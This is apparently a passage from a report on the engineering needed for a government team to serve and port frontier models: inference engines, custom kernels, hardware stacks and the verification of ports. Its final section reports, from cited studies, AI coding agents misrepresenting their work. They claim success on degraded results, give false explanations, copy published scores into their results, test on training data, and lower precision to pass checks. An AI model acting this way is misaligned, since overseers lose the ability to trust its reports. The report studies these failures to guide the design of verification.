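These results exaggerate the penalty of using two nodes for a larger model, because GPT-OSS-120B fits on one of these GPUs. It doesn't need the second node's memory, and it has so few weights to read at each step that dividing them among more GPUs saves little time. Running a separate copy on each of the eight GPUs would have been better. A model that needs two nodes has far more weights to read, so extra GPUs save more time. The tutorial also uses tensor parallelism across the slow links between nodes, which is usually a poor choice. It suggests trying pipeline parallelism as an exercise but gives no results.

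Splitting every layer across two nodes can be the fastest option for a very large model. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the hosting company Umans reports testing the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on two nodes of eight B200s each. It got its fastest single stream on these chips, about 80 tokens per second, by using tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs.

### Trillion-parameter models on one or two nodes

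Similar steps work for a much larger model if it fits on one node. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian public supercomputer Discoverer, covers a trillion-parameter model. The four-bit weights take about 640 GB of an H200 node's memory and leave roughly 450 GB for the cache. The download takes two to four hours. An optional step, which takes 30 to 90 minutes, tests settings for the kernel that runs the experts and saves the best.

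Someone who knows the cluster could probably have K2.6 answering questions within a day or two, in large part because it has the same architecture as K2.5, which vLLM already supported. But if users leave out one option, vLLM does not separate the model's reasoning from its final answer, and a scoring program could then grade the wrong text. The guide is also inconsistent about the size of the 16-bit weights, which it lists as about 2 TB in one place and 550 GB in another.

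Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, is harder to fit. Its files take up 1,561 GB, 25 GB more than a B200 node's total memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists the minimum as one node of eight B300s, which have more memory, or two nodes of B200s. Moonshot's model card recommends 64 or more accelerators, as Spheron notes. The cloud company Hyperstack runs the model on 32 of the older H100s.

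Umans had no early access to K3 and worked from the public download. Within a day, the model was passing tool-use tests on two B200 nodes. The company then spent most of a week comparing five set-ups before opening the service to all customers. Its first set-up, with vLLM, could safely handle only two agent sessions at once. With four or eight, the cache filled and the work stalled. With SGLang and a cache divided across all 16 chips, the same machines had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens.

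However, room in memory does not guarantee a useful speed. Both set-ups levelled off at 400 to 430 output tokens per second in Umans' standard test, so 150 active sessions would each get fewer than three tokens per second. An evaluation team would want something in between and would have to take measurements to find it, as *Kimi K3 from day zero* did.

Umans's deployment of K3 is good evidence that an outside company can run one of the largest open-weight models without the developer's help. But Umans already operated large models on similar machines, and both public engines supported K3 on the day of release. A team without that experience would take longer, and if the engines didn't support the model, someone would have to build that support first.

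### Systems designed for volume

DeepSeek has described the system that served its V3 and R1 models, which each have 671 billion parameters. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours in February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 227 nodes and a peak of 278, each with eight H800 GPUs. The system processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of which were already in a cache on disk, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

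DeepSeek also reported that a node could process about 32,200 uncached input tokens or generate 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's traffic would need 96 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the reported average of 227. Each answer was generated at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the system must have been generating over 90,000 answers at a time, far more than in any government evaluation.

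About nine weeks later, the SGLang developers published a near-replica on 12 nodes with eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. Decode was 5.2 times as fast as with tensor parallelism on pairs of the same type of node. Most of the gain came from expert parallelism across 72 GPUs, which left fewer experts on each GPU and freed memory for batches four times as large.

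When the same chips handle both prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer), a long prompt can delay the next token of every answer in progress. With expert parallelism, the delay spreads to the whole group, because the chips exchange tokens at every layer. Operators can instead give each phase its own chips. The prefill group then sends the resulting KV cache over the network to the decode group.

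Running prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs requires a complete copy of the model in each group, and the operator has to match the group sizes to the traffic. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a DeepSeek-V3 deployment whose basic unit had 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode. The benefit at small scale is modest. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 10.3% more output per GPU from separating the phases on 11 GPUs, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports up to about 10% for another model. On a single node, Umans largely stopped long prompts from interrupting decode by letting the engine mix pieces of those prompts with decode steps. This cut the longest pause between tokens from 22 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

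**Expert load balancing.** A load balancer counts the tokens each expert receives, copies the most heavily used experts and rearranges them all so that each chip gets a similar amount of work. Otherwise, the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. LMSYS added 32 copies to the model's 256 experts in each layer and measured speed-ups of 1.49 times for prefill and 2.54 times for decode. It arranged the experts using data that matched the test, so the gains would probably be smaller on changing traffic.

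The engine overlaps communication with computation by splitting each batch in two, so that the chips can calculate for one half while the other half's data travels between them. In LMSYS's tests, this raised prefill throughput by 27% to 35%. Decode throughput rose by about 25% with 256 requests per chip but fell by 27% with 32 requests per chip. A government team running a few dozen agents would slow its system down by copying this part of the design.

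LMSYS measured its headline speeds in separate tests, with prefill on four nodes and decode on nine, and assumed each time that the other phase could keep up. Together the tests would have needed 13 nodes, but the cluster had only 12, so the two speeds never occurred at the same time.

LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a deployment on 128 H200s that processed 224,000 input tokens per second on four prefill nodes and generated 288,000 output tokens per second on 12 decode nodes. The test used prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 100. At those lengths, the prefill nodes could supply 112 prompts per second, enough for only 11,200 output tokens per second, so the decode nodes would be 96% idle. The post leaves agent tasks, which typically have inputs of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, for future work.

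In December 2025, the vLLM team reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for DeepSeek models with expert parallelism across many nodes, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests, through software changes alone. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* (2026) gives an example that runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on 72 GPUs, compared with a minimum of eight.

| Model | Parameters | Small set-up | Set-up for volume |
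|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 16 H100s | 96 H100s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 16 H200s (8 for the four-bit K2.6) | 128 H200s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 8 B200s | 72 GB300s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 B300s or 16 B200s | 64 or more accelerators |

Large systems are also harder to set up. In NVIDIA's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s*, the command that starts each prefill node has 29 settings. NVIDIA advises users to compile the matrix kernels in advance because compiling them during start-up can cause random timeouts.

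### What the custom kernels do

Engineers can write all of a model's operations in PyTorch, the general-purpose library that most AI researchers use. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate kernel that reads its inputs from the accelerator's memory and writes the result back. Decode involves many small operations, so the chip can spend more time starting kernels and moving data than calculating. Custom kernels combine operations to keep intermediate values on the chip. They can also use features of a particular model that a general library can't rely on because other models may lack them. DeepSeek's three best-known libraries each handle a different part of the work.

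DeepSeek's V3 models store one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for each head, a design called multi-head latent attention (MLA). FlashMLA computes attention directly on these compressed vectors. A standard attention kernel expects full keys and values, so the software would have to expand the vectors first and write the much larger result to memory. A newer version of FlashMLA handles V4's recent tokens and compressed older ones in a single operation, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). On Blackwell chips such as the B200, it accepts only multiples of 128 heads, so SGLang adds empty heads to the data when it splits the model across chips.

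DeepEP sends tokens to their experts and returns the results. Standard communication libraries work best when every chip sends a predictable amount of data, but the router's choices change with every token. DeepEP has one mode for the large batches of prefill and another for decode. The decode mode reserves a fixed amount of memory so that the GPU can replay a recorded sequence of operations without waiting for the CPU to start each one. If a batch needs more memory than that, the program stops with an error.

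DeepGEMM performs general matrix multiplication (GEMM). Each expert receives a different number of tokens, often very few, so multiplying separately for each expert would leave much of the GPU idle. DeepGEMM processes a group of experts in one operation. During prefill, it packs their tokens end to end. During decode, it gives each expert a fixed number of slots, which lets the GPU replay recorded operations here too, and it skips the empty slots. SGLang's engineers had to write another kernel to rearrange DeepEP's prefill output into the order DeepGEMM requires.

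With V4, DeepSeek released a kernel called MegaMoE that combines the work of the last two libraries. It sends the tokens, runs the experts and returns the results in one operation, so some experts can compute while data for others is still on its way.

Generic code can be much slower than these kernels. A simple PyTorch version of V4's cache compression accesses the accelerator's main memory five times. LMSYS reduced this to two and, in the best case, made the step at least ten times as fast. At a million tokens of context, a simple method of choosing which cache entries to read takes over 100 microseconds per layer, compared with about 15 for a custom kernel. V4 Pro has 30 layers that make this choice, so the simple method would add at least 3 milliseconds per token, three times as long as an H200 node needs at best to read all the active weights.

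Speeding up one kernel usually speeds up the whole system by much less. For Kimi K3, vLLM wrote a matrix kernel that was up to twice as fast as the standard one, and total delay in small batches fell by about 10%. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists many improvements that together brought a single request to 113 tokens per second. The gains add up to 68 tokens per second, which implies a starting point of about 45. An evaluation team could work with the slower version, but it would have much more trouble with an engine that had no suitable kernels.

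### When an engine does not support the design

An engine that lacks support for a new model may refuse to load it, run it extremely slowly or produce wrong output. All three happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes an error in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine. One kernel assumed that each token had 4,096 values, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. At first, a check caught the mismatch and stopped the program. NVIDIA's engineers then removed the check without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the engine produced corrupted text under its default settings.

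V4 Pro also ran on AMD's MI355X at launch, but at only one or two tokens per second per user. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, almost entirely by replacing PyTorch fallback code with proper kernels. AMD's separate engine, ATOM, could initially handle only one request at a time.

Kimi K3 shows why a new design can require changes throughout an inference engine. Most of its layers replace the growing KV cache with a fixed-size state that they overwrite at every token. In a normal cache, old entries never change, so several requests can share them. To allow similar sharing with K3, the engine has to save copies of the state at well-chosen points before the model overwrites it. Each request's state takes about 54 MB per chip in SGLang's eight-chip set-up, while the remaining attention layers use about 27 KB per token, and the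 engine has to fit both into the same memory. K3 also uses an unfamiliar expert design, and LMSYS found that none of its existing expert kernels worked without changes.

Moonshot helped the engine developers by sharing the architecture before release and contributing code for the new type of cache to vLLM. NVIDIA supplied several kernels. A government that receives a closed model with an equally unusual design would need similar help from the model's developer.

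Support on the day of release can also be incomplete. vLLM offered K3 support only as a prepared software package because it depended on unreleased versions of other programs. K3 sometimes wrote tool calls in a format that vLLM's parser did not expect, so the calls came back empty, which would look like a model failure in an agent evaluation. vLLM also warns that low scores more often come from answers cut off by a length limit than from wrong answers.

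### The labour in the public engines

Public inference engines contain far more work than any government team could reproduce. By December 2025, vLLM had 1,969 contributors and had received over 950 changes in the previous month. The notes for one SGLang release in October 2025 run to 63 KB (SourceForge, 2025) and probably list several hundred changes, since most entries take one line. In 2026, companies founded by the vLLM and SGLang teams each raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

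These totals overstate what a recipient of one model would need, because they cover hundreds of models and many types of chip, and many contributors make only one small change. Work on a single model is a better guide. LMSYS names 25 people who worked on V4 for its release, including those who adapted the training software. PyTorch names 34 people who improved V4's performance over the next two months, some of whom are also on the LMSYS list. For the earlier DeepSeek replica on 96 GPUs, LMSYS thanks 45 people by name, from SGLang, NVIDIA, LinkedIn and several other groups, and lists 28 changes to SGLang's code.

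None of these lists includes the hours worked. Shan and colleagues say that tuning V4 across all engines and chips took "thousands of engineering hours". A full-time engineer works around 1,700 hours a year, so that is at least one or two person-years and possibly several. These engineers also started with a mature engine that they already knew well.

Much of this effort went into speed, but some of it fixed errors. In its first weeks, SGLang's version of V4 Pro could produce invalid numbers on Blackwell chips because a scale factor was in the wrong format. PyTorch also lists a fix for a bug that made the engine release the same memory twice. A team that downloads an engine on the day of release gets these errors. Waiting a month would avoid many of them, but could use up a 30-day access period.

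Engineers also have to repeat the work for new designs. DeepSeek V4.1 arrived in September 2026, less than five months after V4, with a different compression scheme. Kimi K3.1 Pro then added a new form of attention to K3's design, which required another cache layout in vLLM. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* shows new models arriving almost every month. A government that builds its own engine for one closed model will probably have to revise it for the next, unless the developer keeps the same architecture.

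### Which evaluations can tolerate slow serving

Evaluators do not need most of the efficiency that public operators pursue. A 10% improvement saves a great deal of money for a company with millions of users, but it might finish a government evaluation only a few hours sooner. The table shows how long illustrative amounts of output would take at three speeds from the deployments above. The slowest speed is that of generic code handling one request at a time, the middle is that of Kimi K3 on two B200 nodes, and the fastest is one H200 node's share of the throughput of vLLM's large DeepSeek cluster.

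| Task | Output tokens | 1.5 tokens/s | 400 tokens/s | 17,600 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 short prompts, to study activations | 60,000 | 11 hours | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 questions, four long answers each | 20 million | 5 months | 14 hours | 19 minutes |
| 500 agent runs of 100,000 tokens | 50 million | 1 year | 35 hours | 47 minutes |
| Large-scale sampling or reinforcement learning | 1 billion | 21 years | 4 weeks | 16 hours |

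The middle speed is enough for everything except the last row. The objection is largely right about production systems, but generic code is only fast enough for small experiments. An evaluation team needs working kernels and a serving engine, but usually little optimisation beyond that. If it needs twice the speed, renting machines to run a second copy of the model will often be quicker than spending weeks on kernels.

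Slow answers matter especially little when running a question set, because the questions are independent and nobody is waiting for a particular answer, so the operator can use large batches. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens per second per GPU if each user must receive 50 tokens per second, and 1,376 at the highest throughput. The relative difference is smaller on newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 and 2,965.

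Agent runs are more sensitive to slow serving because each step depends on the one before. At 10 tokens per second, roughly the speed per request in LMSYS's 96-GPU system, a run of 100,000 output tokens takes nearly three hours, however many chips are available. At 50 tokens per second, it takes just over half an hour. Slow serving can also cause a capable model to fail if the task has a time limit or a login on a test network expires after an hour.

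Throughput also depends on how many runs fit in memory at once. Umans' first set-up ran two sessions at 50 to 64 tokens per second each, so the 500 runs in the table would take about five days instead of 35 hours. In a test with recorded coding sessions on eight GB300s, LMSYS found that throughput fell sharply at 16 sessions when every chip kept its own copy of the cache. After engineers divided the cache among the chips, throughput kept rising up to 48 sessions.

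Prefix caching may be the most important feature for agents, because it lets the engine reuse stored results for text it has already processed. In a run of 200 steps, where each step adds 500 tokens from the model and 500 from its tools, an engine without prefix caching reprocesses the whole transcript at every step, or about 20 million tokens per run. With prefix caching, it processes only the new tool output, or 100,000 tokens. Umans' two B200 nodes processed a prompt of a million tokens in 151 seconds, or about 7,000 tokens per second. At that speed, processing the input for 500 runs would take about 17 days without prefix caching and two hours with it. vLLM left the feature off by default for Kimi K3 because the new cache design was still changing, so a team that didn't turn it on could lose more time than all the custom kernels would save.

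Tests that involve people also need fast responses. Experts who probe a model for weaknesses adjust each question based on the last answer, and a study of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task must run the model at close to the speed of a real product. These sessions have few users at a time, so a small set-up with good kernels can serve them well.

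## Moving a model to different hardware

Almost all the deployments above ran on NVIDIA GPUs, with software written for them. A closed model may have been developed on different hardware. Its weights are numbers that any chip can multiply, but the developer's code, kernels and method of dividing the model across chips depend on particular hardware. A team with other chips has to replace some or all of that software and then show that the new version computes the same thing.

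### Three hardware and software stacks

| | NVIDIA GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual software | PyTorch on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | JAX, with the XLA compiler | PyTorch or JAX, with Amazon's Neuron compiler |
| Who writes the kernels | NVIDIA, model developers and open-source engineers | XLA generates most; Google and large users write the rest | Neuron generates most; Amazon and large users write the rest |
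| How the model is divided | The serving engine slices the arrays and sends the messages | Engineers label the arrays; XLA slices them and adds the messages | Libraries slice the arrays; Neuron compiles for a fixed number of cores |
| Usual weight files | A flat list of named arrays | Nested arrays, stored in chunks | PyTorch-style files, sometimes split in advance for each core |
| Formats below 16 bits | Eight-bit floating point from the H100; four-bit from the B200 | Eight-bit integers; eight-bit floating point from the seventh generation | Eight-bit floating point; four-bit from Trainium3 |
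| Fast network | Switches that join 8 GPUs, or 72 in a rack | Direct links between neighbours, across thousands of chips | Direct links between neighbours; switches in the newest systems |

PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, as the program reaches them. JAX hands a whole function to the XLA compiler, which produces a program for the target chip before anything runs. Because XLA compiles for fixed array sizes, each new text length can trigger another compilation, so serving software has to pad texts to a few standard lengths. Another difference, noted in *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is that PyTorch models are objects that hold their weights, while JAX models are functions that take the weights as an input.

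In a PyTorch engine, the code specifies which chip gets which slice of each array and when the chips exchange results. In JAX, an engineer arranges the chips in a grid with named axes and labels each array with the axes to split it along. The XLA compiler then assigns the slices and adds the exchanges. This is convenient for the developer, but most of the communication never appears in the source code, so a team that moves the model to an engine such as vLLM has to work it out again.

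The best way to divide a model across chips also depends on the network. NVIDIA's switches let any GPU in a group reach any other directly. On a TPU grid, messages between distant chips pass through the chips in between. Expert parallelism, where every chip sends tokens to many others, works better with switches, but a TPU grid can connect far more chips on its fast network.

TPUs account for a much smaller share of public code than of AI hardware. Cai and colleagues report that TPUs made up 18.2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but only 4.2% of the framework-based code released with machine-learning papers in 2024 used JAX. A government would probably find it easier to hire people who know PyTorch than people who know JAX.

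### Which stack a government would have to match

Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS Trainium, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). TPUs and Trainium made up most of the training and inference infrastructure for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). NVIDIA said in April 2026 that OpenAI runs some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on GB200 and GB300 systems. Developers of open-weight models mostly publish code for NVIDIA GPUs.

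An NVIDIA cluster therefore looks like the safest choice for a government that can afford only one. OpenAI already uses these chips, Anthropic maintains a version of Claude for them, and Google has adapted Gemini to them. The government should ask each developer for its GPU version before considering writing one. However, a developer may not have finished the GPU version of an unreleased model when a 30-day access period begins. A government could also rent TPUs from Google or Trainium from Amazon and run the developer's software nearly as it is, but it would need staff who know that software. Patel and colleagues note that Google now also sells TPUs to other companies.

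Google's adaptation of Gemini is the clearest public case of a closed frontier model running outside its developer's data centres on another maker's chips. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run on NVIDIA Blackwell systems in customers' own buildings. The service is part of Google Distributed Cloud, which Google fully manages. One version is air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and is authorised by the US government for Secret and Top Secret work. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In April 2026, NVIDIA described Gemini on Blackwell and the newer Blackwell Ultra as in preview.

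The four months between announcement and general release are a poor measure of how much work the port took, because Google had probably started well before April and has not published its staffing. The product shows that a developer can deliver a closed model to a secure government site without leaving the engineering to the customer. Customers can run a question set or an agent evaluation through the API they get, but the announcements mention no access to activations and no way to remove the model's refusals.

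### Porting a JAX model to a GPU cluster

If the developer has no GPU version, the quickest route is to keep the JAX code. XLA also compiles for NVIDIA GPUs, so much of the original program may run with few changes. The team would need to replace kernels written specifically for TPUs, which won't run on GPUs, with ordinary JAX operations. The result will probably be slow, but it gives the team a working reference on its own machines. To get the speed and features of an engine such as vLLM, the team has to rewrite the model in PyTorch.

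1. Record the original. The developer runs a few fixed prompts on its own system and saves the token numbers, the activations after every layer, the experts the router chose and the final scores. The activations for 1,000 tokens would take only a few gigabytes.
2. Convert the checkpoint, which is the saved set of weights. A script renames each array and rearranges it to suit the new code. JAX programs often stack the same matrix from every layer into one large array, which the script has to cut up. They also usually store a matrix with its input dimension first, while PyTorch puts the output first. A square matrix has the same shape either way, so a missed transposition raises no error. The script must also remove any padding and keep scale factors with their weights. Converting the result back and comparing it bit for bit shows whether anything got lost.
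3. Write the model in plain PyTorch, without custom kernels and with 32-bit arithmetic. At that precision DeepSeek V4 Pro would take up 6.4 TB, but the team can test one layer at a time. The experts in one of its layers take 102 GB, which fits on a single H200.
4. Compare each layer separately. The team feeds a layer the input recorded in step 1 and compares its output with the recorded output.
5. Run the whole model from the prompt to the final scores. Small differences should grow gradually from layer to layer.
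6. Add the KV cache. The model should give nearly the same scores whether it reads a text all at once or one token at a time. A mismatch points to an error in the cache or in the marking of positions.
7. Divide the model among chips, add fast kernels and reduce the precision, one change at a time. After each change, the team repeats the comparison.

A convenient measure for step 4 is the relative difference:

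*size of (original output − new output) ÷ size of original output*

"Size" means the square root of the sum of the squared values. If the original ran in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, each rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, so a difference of less than about 1% per layer is usually harmless. A transposed matrix produces a difference of around 100%. A slightly wrong constant is harder to spot, and rounding errors from earlier layers could hide it, so the team should start each layer from the recorded input.

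In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can change which expert the router picks when two experts have almost equal scores. The layer's output then changes a great deal, even if the code is correct. To avoid this during the comparison, the team can make the new setup use the expert choices recorded on the original hardware, and separately count how often the new router picks a different expert.

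Repeating the tests on the full number of chips can catch errors that don't appear on one chip. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026), an AI agent moved a fine-tuning project from a GPU to TPUs. Accuracy was 86.53% on the GPU and 86.54% on one TPU chip, but it fell to 84.89% on four chips. The program still finished without an error, and the agent reported success. A library probably caused the drop by limiting the size of the gradients on each chip before averaging them, whereas the original program limited them once for the whole batch. When asked to explain the drop, the agent attributed it to the TPU's lower-precision arithmetic, which the one-chip result rules out.

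Sun and colleagues also checked that the work ran on the accelerator, because some software silently moves unsupported operations to the CPU. They had the agent stop if the results of a short trial differed from the GPU's by more than a set amount, but six of the seven stops were false alarms. In one of these, the text samples differed only by chance, and the token probabilities matched. Comparing probabilities avoids that problem, though deciding how much difference is acceptable still takes statistical tests.

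### New chips from the same maker

Moving a model between two NVIDIA chips is much easier, but it can still require new kernels and a new way of dividing the model. Three reports on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which share an architecture, show how extensive these changes can be.

The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market under US export limits. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, adapted R1 to it. The H20 has less than a sixth of the eight-bit arithmetic speed of the H800 that DeepSeek used, but about a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it is weak at prefill and relatively good at decode. The team kept prefill within single nodes, using tensor parallelism, and spread the experts over only 16 GPUs for decode. Using 32 GPUs instead made small batches slightly faster, but at 32 requests per GPU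 it reduced throughput from 675 to 585 tokens per second because more traffic had to cross between nodes.

The team's new eight-bit attention kernel was about 70% faster than the 16-bit one, but raised total throughput by only 16.9% at a batch size of 56. The chip's matrix instruction works in blocks of 64 rows, which wastes computation when an expert receives only a few tokens. Another kernel reduced this waste by swapping the roles of the two matrices, which allowed smaller blocks and raised throughput by about 8% in the smallest batches. Overlapping calculation with communication added 8% to 10% in larger batches. Together, these changes raised throughput by perhaps 30% at large batch sizes, a gain that an evaluation team could do without.

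The GB200 belongs to a new generation, Blackwell, and needed more work. The first part of LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* describes how engineers rewrote or adapted five components: the matrix kernels, two attention kernels, the library that sends tokens to experts, and the software that moves the KV cache. The acknowledgements name 21 NVIDIA employees. Decode reached 7,583 tokens per second per GPU, 2.7 times the H100's speed. Because NVLink connects all the GPUs in the rack, the engineers could also stop splitting each batch in two to hide network delays. They warned that small batches on a single node, which most evaluations would use, were not yet optimised and would probably run far below the hardware's potential.

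In the second part, LMSYS raised decode to 13,386 tokens per second, or 4.8 times the H100's speed. This figure reflects both better software and lower precision, with eight bits for attention and four for the experts. At the original precision, decode reached 9,087 tokens per second, about 3.3 times the H100's speed. LMSYS reports only tiny changes in accuracy, but an evaluator would have to decide whether the four-bit version still counts as the developer's model. The published results also depended on an early version of an NVIDIA tool, because the public version lacked a necessary bug fix.

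The GB300 is an upgrade within the Blackwell generation, with 50% more memory than the GB200 and faster hardware for one step of attention. Using that faster hardware required a separate attention kernel, which took 205 milliseconds in a test where the GB200's kernel took 277. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* describes a layout for 128,000-token prompts that uses pipeline parallelism for prefill and spreads the experts over up to 32 GPUs for decode. Each GPU could handle about 36 such requests at once, compared with 20 on the GB200, and throughput rose from 148 to 226 tokens per second per GPU. The system scored 57.2% on a long-text benchmark, close to DeepSeek's published 56.7%.

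NVIDIA has a commercial reason to help with work like this, since fast public software sells its chips. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* explains that chip makers also submit their own recommended settings to the InferenceMAX speed benchmark. A closed model gets no such outside help, but the recipient can avoid most of the problem by renting the exact chip for which the developer wrote its kernels, even if a newer chip has better specifications.

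### Chips from different makers

The best-documented move to AMD is the 26-day effort on DeepSeek V4 Pro described above. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) deployed two workloads on 16 Huawei Ascend 910 devices. One was an image-reading version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that takes up about 540 GB. Benchmarks confirmed that the system served both workloads correctly. Even with an engine that already supported the chip, vLLM-Ascend, Yu concluded that "the total cost of ownership is dominated by engineering effort" rather than by the price of the hardware.

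Even an experienced developer can have trouble keeping several versions of a model equivalent. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025, which InfoQ summarises, describes three faults that had made Claude's answers worse in the preceding weeks:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration for their text length. At its worst, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in one hour.
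- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for nine.
- A hidden bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It concerned a fast, approximate method of finding the highest-scoring tokens, which the software uses when it picks the next one.

The routing error has little to do with porting, but the other two faults were specific to TPUs. Anthropic had "strict equivalence standards", the original engineers and very many users who could complain. A government team would not have those users, but its task would be simpler because it would run one model on one type of chip and would not need to change the software every week. Weak testing may also have caused some of the trouble. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only printed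 its output, so no automatic system could have used it to catch the fault. Saved reference outputs like those in step 1 would help automatic tests catch such faults.

### Whether AI agents can do the porting

Experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents reduce this burden but don't eliminate it, because they already do much of the work of writing code but are less dependable at showing that the code is correct.

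Translating code between frameworks is the easiest part of the move. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 convert 12 PyTorch projects to JAX on the same GPUs, and the results passed 116 of 117 checks. The checks required outputs and gradients to match, checkpoints to load in both versions, and generated text to agree token for token.

The main experiment also changed the hardware. Seven agents each received 20 PyTorch projects and a TPU machine without machine-learning software, and had to reproduce the original results in JAX. Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 15 projects (75%), averaging $92 and 8.7 hours per project. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with nine (45%), and the average success rate across all seven agents was 31%. Faults in the new code caused 47% of the failures in the first round.

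Agents also submitted results that looked better than they were. Of 102 results that reached the target number, AI judges rejected 56, often because the agent had broken the rules or measured the wrong thing. One agent wrote the published score into its results next to its own, and another tested a model on its training data. Opus 5 did best largely because it ran the full experiment and compared its result with the published one before finishing.

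Sun and colleagues' agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, preserved the original behaviour in eight of ten projects, with an average of 2.4 human interventions each. The agent's fees were $2 to $23 per project. Of its 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error. Thirteen of the 26 were severe slowdowns or growing memory use, which ordinary monitoring would reveal. But in at least two projects the computation itself went wrong, and only a comparison with the GPU run exposed the mistake.

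These projects were far smaller than a frontier model, and most ran on a single machine. They also moved from GPUs to TPUs, while a government would more often need to move from TPUs to GPUs. That may be easier, since agents are trained on much more code for GPUs.

A large model also needs fast kernels. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 92% of general PyTorch operations but only 68% of operations from vLLM. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50 vLLM operations. The hardest operations included paged attention, quantised matrix multiplication and mixture-of-experts computation, and a model like V4 Pro depends on all three.

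Results on other makers' chips varied with the agent. One specialised agent fell from 87% on NVIDIA to 25% on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 stayed between 83% and 96% on all six platforms, although on one its kernels ran at less than a fifth the speed of the standard ones.

Kernels that work alone can fail inside a complete model. In *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels that ran up to 6.6 times as fast as the existing ones in isolation, but whole models sped up by at most 1.25 times on average. Language-model serving stayed within 6% of its previous speed. Only 22 of 110 sets of kernels ran correctly as delivered. Matching expert kernels would be a good result for a team that had none, but in these tests the researchers restored the existing kernel whenever an agent's kernel broke the model. A team porting an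 unpublished model design may have only slow, generic code to fall back on.

Some apparent speed-ups disappear under stricter testing. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a faster baseline and hidden tests, which reduced the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, meaning they were on average slower than ordinary PyTorch. *CuTeGen* (2026) reports that models pushed to optimise often lower the numerical precision and still pass the usual tolerance checks.

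Most of these experiments used models weaker than today's best, so current success rates are probably higher. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed about 58% of the real GPU programming tasks in *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), averaging under ten minutes per task. Sun and colleagues cite a Google agent system, used in production, that was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as engineers working by hand at moving models from TensorFlow, an older framework, to JAX.

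Google, however, could compare the two systems directly. A government team that cannot see the original system needs the developer to provide recorded activations and scores. Without them, neither the team nor an agent can tell whether the port is faithful. With them, an agent can work through the layers overnight and correct its own mistakes until the numbers match. The team should keep some of the recorded prompts away from the agent and use them for the final check, since agents sometimes write code that reproduces the expected numbers without porting the model correctly.

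Confidentiality may limit which agent the team can use, because the developer of a closed model is unlikely to let a government send the model's source code to a competitor's API. The team might have to use the developer's own agent or run an open-weight model on its own machines. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that could be used this way, succeeded with 40% of the projects in *XStack*, compared with 75% for Opus 5.

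## Whether a model behaves the same on someone else's servers

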